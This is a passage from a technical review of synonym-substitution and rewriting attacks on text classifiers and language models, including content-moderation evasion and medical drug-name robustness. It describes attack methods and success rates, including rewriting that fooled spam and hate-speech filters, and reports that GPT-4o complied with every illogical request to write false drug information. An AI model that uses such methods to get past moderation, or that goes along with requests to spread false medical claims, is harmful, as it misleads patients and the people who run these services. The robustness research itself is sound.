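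Frequency may still matter in combinations of words. *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared the average frequency of the words, pairs and longer sequences in each text before and after six attacks on three kinds of network. The average fell in 91.3% of the adversarial examples for single words and in 93.5% for pairs of neighbouring words. One attack changed "impressed by" to "stunning by". "Stunning" was more common in the training set than "impressed" (22 occurrences against 6), but the pair "stunning by" never occurred there.

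Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on blends of synonyms, weighted towards rare words or pairs. Ordinary adversarial training uses gradients to choose the weights instead. On IMDB, average accuracy under three attacks rose from 10.7% to 69.3% with pair frequencies and to 68.2% with gradients. On AG's News, it rose from 59.1% to 85.5% with pair frequencies and to 86.1% with gradients. So frequency is a good guide to which synonyms to train a classifier on. But both methods expose the classifier to many synonyms, which may help even if those synonyms aren't rare.

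Chiang and Lee (2022) provide more direct evidence against the idea that an altered text is simply unlike the training data. In *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, they recorded the output of each of BERT's twelve layers for training texts and measured how unusual other texts were by comparison. Texts from a different dataset stood out from the first layer, while adversarial texts looked normal until about the tenth. The adversarial texts' overall choice of words was also close to that of ordinary texts, which is unsurprising when an attack changes less than a quarter of the words. The late anomaly may arise partly because most attacks stop once the label changes, which leaves the text close to the boundary between labels. Consistent with this, the classifier was less confident about adversarial texts.

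People can fool a classifier with more familiar words than automated attacks use. Mozes and colleagues later found that crowd workers also tended to replace words with rarer ones, but the drop in frequency was smaller than for any automated attack.

### When the classifier and the checker disagree

An attack succeeds if the classifier responds strongly to a change that the similarity check barely registers. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse this gap mathematically. They treat a small rewording as a move u, which can combine several directions. Two matrices, A and B, record how far each move shifts the list of numbers that represents the text. The shift is √(uᵀAu) in the classifier and √(uᵀBu) in the checker. If the checker tolerates a shift of at most η, the largest possible shift in the classifier is

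η√λ

where λ is the largest number for which Au = λBu has a solution other than zero. Mathematicians call it the top generalised eigenvalue of A and B. It is large when some direction moves the classifier's list a lot and the checker's very little.

Only movement towards the boundary between two labels can change the prediction. Let γ be the distance to the boundary, and let Σ be the square of the largest movement towards it per unit of the checker's tolerance. A flip is possible when

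η√Σ > γ.

Σ is at most λ, and the smallest tolerance that permits a flip is Z = γ/√Σ. These results are exact only for very small moves because they rely on a linear approximation of both models around the original text.

Suppose a review can change in two directions, topic and tone, and each unit of either moves the classifier's list by 1. The checker's list moves by 1 per unit of topic but only 0.2 per unit of tone, a plausible weakness because a sentence encoder's output barely changes when a word is replaced with its antonym. The classifier's score moves towards the boundary by 0.6 per unit of topic and 0.8 per unit of tone. The score must move by 1 to reach the boundary, and the checker's list may move by at most 0.3.

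| Move (topic, tone) | Shift in the checker | Movement towards the boundary | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0) | 0.3 | 0.18 | No |
| (0, 1.50) | 0.3 | 1.20 | Yes |
| (0.04, 1.48), the best mix | 0.3 | 1.21 | Yes |

On a graph with topic on the horizontal axis and tone on the vertical axis, the changes the checker accepts fill an ellipse 0.6 wide and 3 tall. The classifier's decision boundary is a sloping line that cuts off the top of the ellipse, and every accepted change beyond it is a successful attack. In this example, λ is 25, Σ is about 16.4 and Z is about 0.25.

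Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial sentiment, with a small Sentence-BERT model as the checker. They used 190 sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly and whose sentiment all the human annotators agreed on. For 185 of these, they could also estimate the directions from real paraphrases, usually about 35 per sentence. Typically, λ was about 30 times Σ when they used the paraphrases and over 100 times Σ when they used artificial blends of words. The rewordings that move FinBERT's list the most therefore hardly move it towards another label, so they are mostly harmless.

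Z was good at ranking sentences by vulnerability. Given one sentence that a paraphrase within a typical distance could flip and one that no such paraphrase could, Z ranked them correctly 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). Its rank correlation with the smallest distance at which a paraphrase changed the label was 0.58, but it always underestimated that distance. At the largest tolerance, the theory predicted that 97% of the sentences could be flipped, while a search through all the paraphrases found flips for 39%. Those paraphrases covered few of the possible rewordings, and the linear approximation exaggerates the effect of large moves.

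The 91% is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because Z includes γ, the distance to the boundary, and sentences near the boundary are easy to flip under any theory. None of the experiments compares Z with γ alone. The researchers also calculated Z from the same paraphrases whose flips they then used it to predict. Because the paraphrases reworded whole sentences, the result may not carry over to single-word swaps.

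### Small shifts that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that even a linear model of images is easy to fool. Suppose an image has n pixels, the model multiplies each by a weight of average size m, and an attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction moves the score the way they want. The score then moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes by only ε.

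Text has a close counterpart in Naive Bayes, where the score is a starting value b plus one contribution v for each word:

s = b + v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(xₙ).

A positive score means a positive label. If an attack replaces some of the words, the score changes by the sum of the differences v(new word) − v(old word). Suppose a negative review has a score of −1.5, or an 18% probability of being positive, and contains four neutral words that contribute nothing. Each has a synonym that contributes 0.4 because it happens to be about 1.5 times as frequent in positive training reviews. One swap raises the score to −1.1, or 25%. All four raise it to 0.1, or 52%, which changes the label even though the synonyms would look harmless to a reader.

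The exhaustive test by Yang and colleagues is consistent with the effects of swaps accumulating, since many film-review sentences kept their predicted label under every one-word swap but not under some combination of up to four. In BERT, however, these effects do not simply add, because each depends on the surrounding words. A few swaps can be enough because replacing a word is a much larger change than slightly altering a pixel. Accumulation matters most when an attack must use close synonyms, since each tends to have a small effect. When an attack can choose words freely, as SP-Attack does, one swap is often enough.

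### Whether bigger or better-trained models should do better

If chance correlations between words and labels are the cause, more labelled text should help, because chance differences in how often a word appears under each label shrink as the counts grow. A larger network trained on the same text would still find the same correlations. If rare words are the cause, more text should also help, including unlabelled pre-training text, because it gives a model more examples of how people use those words.

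The other two explanations give no reason to expect size alone to make a classifier robust. In the geometric analysis, a classifier becomes safer if training moves texts further from the boundary or makes the score less sensitive to rewording, and a larger network may do neither. A better checker would block more attacks without changing the classifier. The accumulation argument applies to a model of any size if its score responds roughly linearly to many words. Training on altered texts could still reduce the effect of each swap.

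Pre-trained models are more robust than older ones. In the tests by Mozes and colleagues, PWWS reduced accuracy on IMDB to 10.2% for a convolutional network and 1.6% for an LSTM, compared with 41.0% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa is also larger and has a different design, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference. Size made little difference in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where SP-Attack succeeded on average 87.6% of the time against BERT and 85.6% against the smaller DistilBERT.

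*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested the effect of size more systematically, using classifiers fine-tuned from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Size appeared to help Qwen2.5 on IMDB, but not on spam or a word-length task. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of tokens that changes the output. It is not designed to preserve natural wording, so the results are only indirect evidence about synonyms.

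## Large language models used as classifiers

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled examples. A large language model can instead classify text from a written instruction. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, known as a zero-shot classifier. The developer gives the model an instruction, such as to decide whether a message is spam, along with the message. The model answers in words, and a program maps the answer to a label.

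A large language model used as a classifier without task-specific training can't learn chance correlations between words and labels from a task's training set. It may still have learned similar associations in pre-training, and the other explanations for flipped predictions could also apply to it.

### Attacks without confidence scores

TextFooler and similar attacks require the probability of the correct label after each swap, to measure how far it has fallen. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, but many commercial services return only the finished text. Even when the probabilities are available, they are an awkward substitute for a classifier's scores, because they measure how likely a particular wording of the answer is, and the same answer can have many wordings.

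An attacker who sees only the model's answer can still use label-only attacks, but most of these require many queries, which is slow if the service limits how often a user can send them.

*Confidence Elicitation* presents a way to recover some of the missing information by asking the model how sure it is. The attacker first asks for several guesses at the label, 20 in the tests on film reviews and news, and then asks the model to rate its confidence in them on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds to the total α for its label, and a more confident guess adds more. The estimated probability of label c is its share of all the totals:

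μ_c = α_c / Σⱼ αⱼ

The attack then selects up to five words at random, tries synonyms from the counter-fitted embeddings, and keeps a swap if it lowers the estimate for the current label. It outperformed the best earlier label-only attack against Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, succeeding more often, using fewer queries, and keeping the altered texts closer to the originals.

The method works only if the attacker can ask for confidence ratings or the service already reports them. Someone who posts a comment on a moderated website cannot change the moderator's instruction and sees only whether the comment stays up.

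### Synonym rewriting across 23 models

The broadest test of synonyms on large language models used question answering instead of classification. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, the original and reworded versions of three tests. MMLU has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. SQuAD has questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia passage, and the researchers used 1,000 of them. AMEGA has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and a language model marks the answers against medical guidelines.

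Llama 3.3 70B reworded each test in two ways. In one version, it replaced words with synonyms, under instructions to preserve the meaning and technical terms. In the other, it kept the words and changed the sentence structure, for instance from active to passive. The researchers did not search for rewordings that cause errors, so the results are closer to the effect of ordinary variation in wording than to that of an attack. The table shows the average losses.

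| Test | Measure | Loss with synonyms | Loss with changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | Word overlap with the correct answer (F1), in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Marks out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Synonym substitution caused a statistically significant drop in MMLU accuracy for 22 of the 23 models. GPT-5 nano's accuracy fell the most, by 10.2 points from 69.6%. The models' ranking hardly changed on MMLU but shifted more on the other tests. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1 nano fell from eighth to twelfth. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure.

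Larger models lost more on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of a model's size and how much it lost. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67 respectively.

The MMLU correlation is a misleading measure of robustness, because a weak model has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options scores 25%, and the two weakest models scored 13.3% and 25.7% before any rewording. A fairer comparison divides each model's loss by the amount by which its original accuracy exceeded 25%. The last column of the table gives this ratio for three model families, calculated from the published scores.

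| Model | Original MMLU accuracy | Points lost with synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
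| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

On this measure, the largest Llama and Qwen models lost a smaller share than the smallest ones, but size made almost no difference for Gemma.

### Lost terms and lost meaning

The shares in the last column are similar, so the MMLU result may instead have occurred because the rewriting made some questions unanswerable. If every model had to guess at 18% of the questions for this reason, a model with an original accuracy of 80% would lose about 10 points and one with 60% would lose about 6, which is roughly what happened. The same pattern would appear if all the models were equally sensitive to wording, so the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

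An example from Kostić and colleagues shows how the rewriting could have lost meaning. The question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others, and the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The rewriting changed this to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Both changes replaced the name of a psychological theory with a phrase that doesn't name one. The instruction to preserve technical terms evidently didn't always work, and Kostić and colleagues report no human ratings of the rewritten questions.

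In the same example, the change in sentence structure left all four answer options untouched. The gap between 7.72 and 1.64 points may therefore come partly from rewriting the answers, not just from models being more sensitive to words than to structure. On SQuAD, the synonym rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage intact, and the gap was only 0.66 points. Some models may also have seen MMLU questions during training. Rewording would make memorised answers harder to retrieve, a problem that does not arise when a classifier handles new messages.

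These differences limit how far the result applies to classification. Multiple-choice questions resemble classification in that the model picks from a fixed list, but a spam filter uses the same labels for every message, and nobody rewords them. An exam question can also depend on a single exact term, while a film review usually expresses its opinion several times. The 7.72 points are therefore not an estimate of how many more errors a classifier would make on reworded texts. Nor are they an upper limit on the damage from an attack, since an attacker can try many rewordings and keep the most damaging one.

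### A second test with checked rewordings

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found much smaller losses for most models. They had GPT-4o reword the questions in six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Three annotators rated the quality of the rewordings from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The table shows average accuracy for five of the eight models when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary.

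| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.6% | −0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 69.1% | −4.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 81.1% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 65.6% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 46.2% | +2.7 |

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. Its score fell by 9.3 points on MMLU with Kostić and colleagues' synonyms and by an average of 0.8 points with GPT-4o's. The studies used different tests and instructions, but the quality of the rewriting probably accounts for much of the gap. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language. That would explain why Llama 3.1 8B improved.

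GPT-5 is the exception, but its loss was not specific to synonyms. It also lost 5.7 points when GPT-4o changed the sentence structure and 4.6 when GPT-4o could reword freely. The size of the effect is uncertain because it varied greatly between the six tests. The 95% interval for the most damaging of the three kinds of rewording is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

*Brittlebench* is likely to be cited for its headline figure, a fall in accuracy of up to about 21 percentage points. The figure comes from Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when the researchers put extra quotation marks around the prompt. This test did not involve synonym substitution.

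### Why misspellings do more damage

Typing errors lowered the scores of even the strongest models in *Brittlebench*, by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, swapped adjacent letters, or inserted fillers such as "um", and measured accuracy on four tests of reading, common sense and mathematics. They did not test synonyms, despite the paper's title.

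When one word in ten contained a mistyped letter, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. These results come from only a small subset of the questions, so the difference between the two settings is uncertain. Fillers had almost no effect on the four smaller models tested with them.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to how a model splits text into pieces. A familiar word such as "melted" is often a single piece, but "meltde" breaks into unusual fragments. The model then works with the wrong pieces and gives them too much weight when it combines information from across the text, which the researchers call attention diversion. Correcting only the weights reduced accuracy in three of the four models. Correcting both the weights and the pieces recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three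 models.

Most synonyms are correctly spelled words, so this mechanism should affect them much less. A control experiment in the study supports this. Replacing words with others that sound the same, as speech-recognition software might, caused no fragmentation. Llama 3.3 70B then answered 91% of the yes/no questions and 93% of the mathematics problems correctly, compared with 88% and 95% on the original text. There were only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The rarest synonyms may still break into fragments, and attacks tend to choose rare words.

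Damage to a text matters most when the lost information appears nowhere else in it, and this may also hold for synonym substitution. In mathematics problems that a model had originally solved, swapping letters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. In a separate experiment, damaging the part of a problem needed for the answer lowered the score by 21.0 points, while damaging an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowered it by 2.5. A few bad synonym swaps should therefore affect a classifier less in a long review than in a one-sentence claim.

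### A decision model under attack

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested synonym substitution on tasks much closer to classification. Its main target was Jev, a language model from the company TypeSafe that returns a decision instead of text. The decision can be the probability that a statement is true, a choice from a list, or a level on a scale. Web services use such models for tasks such as moderating posts and sorting support requests. Jev reports its probabilities, which an attacker can use to guide the attack, whereas an ordinary chatbot does not provide them.

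The test set has 862 questions from 71 scenarios. In the synonym attack, a language model proposed replacements for the most important words, and the search could use up to 256 queries per question. Hu and colleagues attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly. Because Jev can give different answers to the same input, they counted an attack as successful if at least two of three repeated calls gave a wrong answer. On unaltered questions, 0.17% of the repeated calls gave a wrong answer.

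The synonym attack initially appeared to succeed on 27.5% of the questions. The rate fell to 9.1% after language models reviewed the altered texts and removed those in which the correct answer might have changed. These figures imply that the review rejected roughly three quarters of the apparent successes. Rearranging a sentence succeeded 8.0% of the time, and changing characters succeeded 24.1% of the time.

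Hu and colleagues say the attack, which succeeded 9.1% of the time, barely moved the model. That rate is low compared with TextFooler's success rates of over 80% against BERT, but it is within the 5.3% to 13.9% range that TFAdjusted, the version with strict checks, achieved against BERT. The low rate may therefore be due as much to the validity review as to any improvement in the model.

The figure is uncertain for other reasons too. The stricter stage of the review covered only altered texts that had fooled at least one model, so invalid texts that fooled none could stay in the total and lower the measured success rate. The review also ignored grammar, so it accepted "In what manner many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?" as a version of a question that began "How many". Jev still answered the altered question correctly. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer was the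 one that Jev had given consistently over ten runs. This selection may favour questions on which Jev's answer is hard to change.

Finding a successful set of synonyms took a median of 109 queries. Without a search, a single proposed edit to the characters, words or sentence structure succeeded in only 0.8% of a sample. The synonym-altered texts that Hu and colleagues found to fool Jev also fooled eight openly available decision models 3.2% to 10.4% of the time. A search against each of those models would probably have found more texts that fooled it.

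Even successful swaps rarely produced a confident mistake. Many services act on a model's decision automatically only if its confidence is above a threshold, and pass the rest to a person. With a threshold of 0.8, 78.6% of Jev's answers to the synonym-altered questions were still above the threshold, and only 0.9% of those were wrong. The main harm to such a service would be extra work for its reviewers.

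An attacker who can add text would have little reason to use synonym substitution against large language models, because other attacks work much better. Inserting a flawed argument for the wrong answer succeeded 77.2% of the time, and inserting an instruction to give that answer succeeded 92.0% of the time. Synonym substitution is still a useful test of how these models handle wording.

### Texts rewritten by another language model

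Sultana and colleagues tested zero-shot classifiers against attacks that could rewrite whole sentences, so their results cover more than synonym substitution. One or more language models rewrote spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and false news claims until the target labelled them harmless or eight rounds of feedback had passed. The table shows success rates for the stronger of their two methods on GPT-4o and for PromptAttack, an older method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase.

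| Texts | Rewriting with feedback, GPT-4o | Rewriting with feedback, Llama 3 70B | PromptAttack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.5% | 63.5% | 1.0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% | 0% |
| False news claims | 65.5% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Spam, second collection | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0% |

The PromptAttack results are consistent with the 0.8% for single edits in *JevAdvBench*. Small changes made without feedback from the target model almost never cause these models to misclassify text.

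The high success rates for rewriting with feedback are harder to interpret, because the new label may be correct for many of the rewritten texts. A language model judged whether each rewriting was similar enough to the original. Sultana and colleagues also inspected the results themselves and found that hateful and toxic texts had often become less aggressive, spam had lost its links and phone numbers, and some false claims had turned into openly fictional scenarios. On GPT-4o, the success rate was highest for hate speech, where softening the language can easily change the correct label. Spam is probably a better test, since a polite advertisement is still spam and a sender can put the link back in. But without human labels for the rewritten texts, the share of valid adversarial examples is unknown even for spam.

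### The gap in tests of current models

Few studies search for damaging synonyms against a large general-purpose model on an ordinary classification task. The searches mostly run on small models because each text can take hundreds of queries. *PivotAttack*, from March 2026, is typical. It presents a label-only attack that looks for a small set of words that keep the predicted label the same. To find them, it replaces random selections of the other words with an "unknown word" marker and checks whether the label changes. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the label was stable as long as "great" and "character" remained. The attack then replaces those words with near neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings.

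With a limit of 100 queries, the study found zero-shot language models highly vulnerable and fine-tuned ones more robust. However, it tested only two language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and one from the small Gemma 3 family. Models that small may follow the classification instruction poorly even without an attack, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

The evidence on stronger models is indirect. GPT-5.4 was tested on misspellings, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were tested on reworded exam questions that were not optimised to fool them. Jev was tested with an actual search for adversarial inputs, but it is a specialised model. None of these studies ran a synonym search against the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 on a standard task such as sentiment or topic classification, so the success rate of such attacks on those models under strict validity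 checks remains unmeasured.

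## Evidence from medicine

Doctors, patients and researchers use different names for the same drugs and diseases, so a medical classifier has to handle synonyms even when nobody is trying to fool it. Drug-safety teams use classifiers to find relevant descriptions of side effects in patients' online posts and doctors' case reports. Systems such as *LiSA* screen research papers for serious adverse drug events. Coding software turns clinicians' notes into standard diagnosis codes for billing and statistics. Clinics can also use classifiers for triage, to sort patients' messages by urgency. The main experiments on synonyms concern side effects, drug names and research papers, so they are only indirect evidence about triage and diagnosis coding.

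### Exact synonyms and false ones

Few ordinary English words have perfect synonyms, but experts have compiled long lists of equivalent medical names. The largest collection, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), gives each concept an identifier and lists the names that share it. *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis code for "unspecified essential hypertension", which doctors may also call "primary hypertension" or "hypertension nos". Another database, RxNorm, links brand-name drugs to their generic names, such as Advil to ibuprofen.

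General-purpose attacks don't use these lists, and they can replace a drug or disease with a term that means something else. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) compares two attacks on a sentence about a patient with pulmonary eosinophilia, a lung condition, who was taking clozapine. BAE, a general-purpose attack, changed the drug to "hydrochloride", a kind of salt rather than a drug name, and the condition to "pulmonary disease". Mondal's own attack changed them to "clozapinum", the drug's Latin name, and "Loeffler Syndrome", which a medical vocabulary lists as a synonym.

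Even curated drug names can be wrong in context. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, started with 2,271 generic drugs and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm. Some of the brand names, such as "today" and "perform", are also everyday words. When the researchers swapped names automatically, physicians found combination drugs replaced by a single ingredient, skin creams where the patient needed an injection, and products for animals. After several rounds of checks, the researchers kept one brand name for each of 525 generic drugs.

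A synonym can also be correct but unusual. In another of Mondal's examples, "schizophrenia" became "dementia Praecox", an obsolete term that a psychiatrist would recognise but probably not write. The synonym lists are incomplete too, and *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy* reports that missing synonyms make software worse at matching disease names. A classifier that is robust to every listed name may still fail on an unlisted name that patients use.

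### Attacks on classifiers of side effects

Mondal's BBAEG is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's probabilities. It first finds the names of drugs and diseases and looks up their synonyms, treating a name of several words as one unit, which most attacks cannot do. It then ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the probabilities, as TextFooler does. It works down the list, replacing medical names with their listed synonyms and other words with BERT's ten most likely words for that position, subject to checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. If no synonym changes the label, it tries misspellings and added symbols, and finally writes numbers as words.

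Mondal tested the attack on a collection of tweets and a collection of sentences from medical case reports. The classifiers had to decide whether each text mentioned an adverse drug event. SciBERT, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT are versions of BERT trained on scientific or medical text.

| Target model | Tweets, before | Tweets, TextFooler | Tweets, BBAEG | Case reports, before | Case reports, TextFooler | Case reports, BBAEG |
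|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83% | 52% | 44% | 85% | 59% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 82% | 66% | 57% | 86% | 75% | 70% |
| SciBERT | 85% | 45% | 38% | 88% | 53% | 50% |
| BioBERT | 86% | 51% | 37% | 87% | 51% | 45% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81% | 47% | 46% | 81% | 54% | 50% |

RoBERTa was the most robust, losing 25 points on tweets and 16 on case reports (the paper's text gives the range as 10–20%), even though the attack changed about a fifth of the words, compared with about an eighth for BERT. BioBERT lost 49 and 42 points. Mondal suggests that the specialised models are more sensitive to small changes because they already know the vocabulary. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rare words cause errors, since a model trained on more medical text should cope better with unusual medical names. The experiment does not test either explanation.

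Because BBAEG can also misspell words, the table overstates the effect of synonyms. When Mondal tested each kind of change separately on two of the models, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 35 points and scrambled letters by 38. Synonyms alone can therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy.

Two biomedical experts judged 100 altered texts from each attack on each collection. They correctly labelled 94% of BBAEG's tweets and 90% of its case-report sentences, compared with 85% and 78% for TextFooler. In tests on film reviews, stricter checks on meaning had made attacks far less successful, but on medical text BBAEG, which used better synonyms, preserved the correct label more often and also fooled the classifiers more often. BBAEG also makes other kinds of change, which may explain some of its advantage, but a good medical vocabulary gives an attacker more valid replacements than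 a general list of similar words.

### When the replaced word is the one to label

Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) ran another early test in *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*. They used software to find the chemicals and diseases in medical abstracts and replaced each with its closest match in the UMLS, without searching for words that would cause errors. For example, "warfarin" became "potassium warfarin". They then had BERT models trained on medical text mark the chemicals or diseases. This task, named entity recognition, labels each word instead of the whole text.

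The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct and the share of correct names that the model marks. For one of the models, F1 fell from 0.894 to 0.741 for chemicals and from 0.828 to 0.345 for diseases. Araujo and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the greater number of annotated diseases, but there were only about a third more diseases than chemicals (5,818 against 4,409), so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

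Models may memorise how particular words were labelled in training. *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?* attributes 36 of 100 sampled errors to this kind of memorisation. In the training data, "encephalopathy" was always the first word of a disease name, so BioBERT missed the start of "acute encephalopathy". A synonym with an extra word or a different word order can cause the same mistake.

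Training on the original texts plus altered copies raised F1 on the altered disease names from 0.345 to 0.808, while F1 on the originals fell from 0.828 to 0.805. Part of this gain may be specific to this test, because the same software produced the replacements for training and testing. A model could learn how UMLS entries are usually worded without learning to handle the names that patients use.

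Araujo and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge how similar two medical sentences were. Replacing names in one sentence of each pair did not lower the correlation with human ratings, which was 0.832 before and 0.844 after. But training on altered copies lowered the correlation on the original sentences to 0.723, so the paper's conclusion that this training does not significantly reduce performance does not hold for every task.

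### Brand names and generic names

Brand names are a natural test of synonym substitution because people use them constantly. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) notes that prescriptions typically give the brand name, while Gallifant and colleagues found that medical exam questions overwhelmingly use generic names. Their test, RABBITS, replaces generic names with brand names in 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA, two multiple-choice medical exams. Physicians removed questions in which the swap caused an error or ambiguity.

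Accuracy fell by an average of about 4 points across 23 language models. The table shows four of them.

| Model | MedMCQA, generic | MedMCQA, brand | MedQA, generic | MedQA, brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 66.7% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
| Phi-3 medium | 72.4% | 60.3% | 58.5% | 53.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.5% | 79.9% | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 86.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% |

Llama 3 70B's drop in accuracy on MedMCQA amounts to 40 questions. The figures for some commercial models look doubtful, since GPT-3.5 averaged 97.3% on the original questions, well above GPT-4o, a stronger model.

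When asked directly, the larger models matched brand names to generic drugs correctly more than 97% of the time, so ignorance of the names doesn't explain the losses. The models evidently failed to apply that knowledge when answering a different question. *When helpfulness backfires*, a later study of the same drug pairs, found a similar gap. GPT-4o could match the names almost perfectly, but it complied with all 50 illogical requests to write false information about the drugs. This is weaker evidence about synonyms because the failure also involves the model's tendency to go along with requests.

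Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-word sequences from the exams and found overlaps for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. However, performance fell less on MedQA than on MedMCQA, the opposite of what we would expect if memorising the exact wording made models fragile. A model might recognise a memorised question even with one name changed, so memorisation could have hidden some of its sensitivity to names.

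The rarity of brand names is another possible cause. The median generic name appears 136,682 times in Dolma and the median brand name 698 times, so the models have had far fewer examples of what doctors write about a drug under its brand name.

### Clues inside a drug's name

Generic names also contain information that brand names lack, because their endings often indicate the type of drug. Ampicillin, for instance, shares the ending "-cillin" with related antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models invented names with real endings, such as "dimicillin". The models were much more likely to treat these as real drugs than names with invented endings, such as "dimiglimto", and some models also accepted "tablecillin".

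To find out how much models rely on endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues replaced the beginning of a name, its ending, or both with invented letters. They recorded the probability p that the model gave to the correct definition in a multiple-choice question. The ending's share of the model's apparent knowledge is

(p(invented beginning, real ending) − p(all invented)) / (p(real name) − p(all invented)).

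Suppose a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the ending is real, and 0.1 when the whole name is invented. The ending then accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between the real and invented names, or 75%. The researchers averaged this share over ten invented versions of each name and calculated similar scores for the beginning and for the combination of the two.

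Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) tests three open models, each with about seven billion parameters, on 653 drugs. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo 3 relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the full name for 115. For 384 drugs, its answers to the real name were not reliably different from its answers to an invented one. The share of drugs for which the ending mattered most was 12–18%, depending on the form of the question. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo tended to rely more on the ending for drugs that were rarer in its training text, although the correlation was weak (−0.21).

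The ending of a drug's name is often a good clue to how the drug works, but it cannot distinguish between drugs that share it. In one answer, OLMo described the antihistamine antazoline as if it worked like naphazoline, a decongestant. Reliance on endings could also explain part of the loss of accuracy in RABBITS, because replacing a generic name with a brand name usually removes the ending. Neither study tested this, and the larger models in RABBITS may rely less on endings.

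Names can mislead models in other ways. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, asked models for the ingredients of 220 traditional Chinese medicines. New Snow Tablets contain no snow, but the models often took names literally or listed common herbs instead. One model listed liquorice for 153 of the medicines, when only 55 contain it. When asked whether a list of ingredients was correct, models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Giving a model relevant entries from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia raised accuracy to 82%. For drug names, looking up a reference may therefore be more reliable than expecting a model to have learned every equivalent.

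### Sorting research papers by study design

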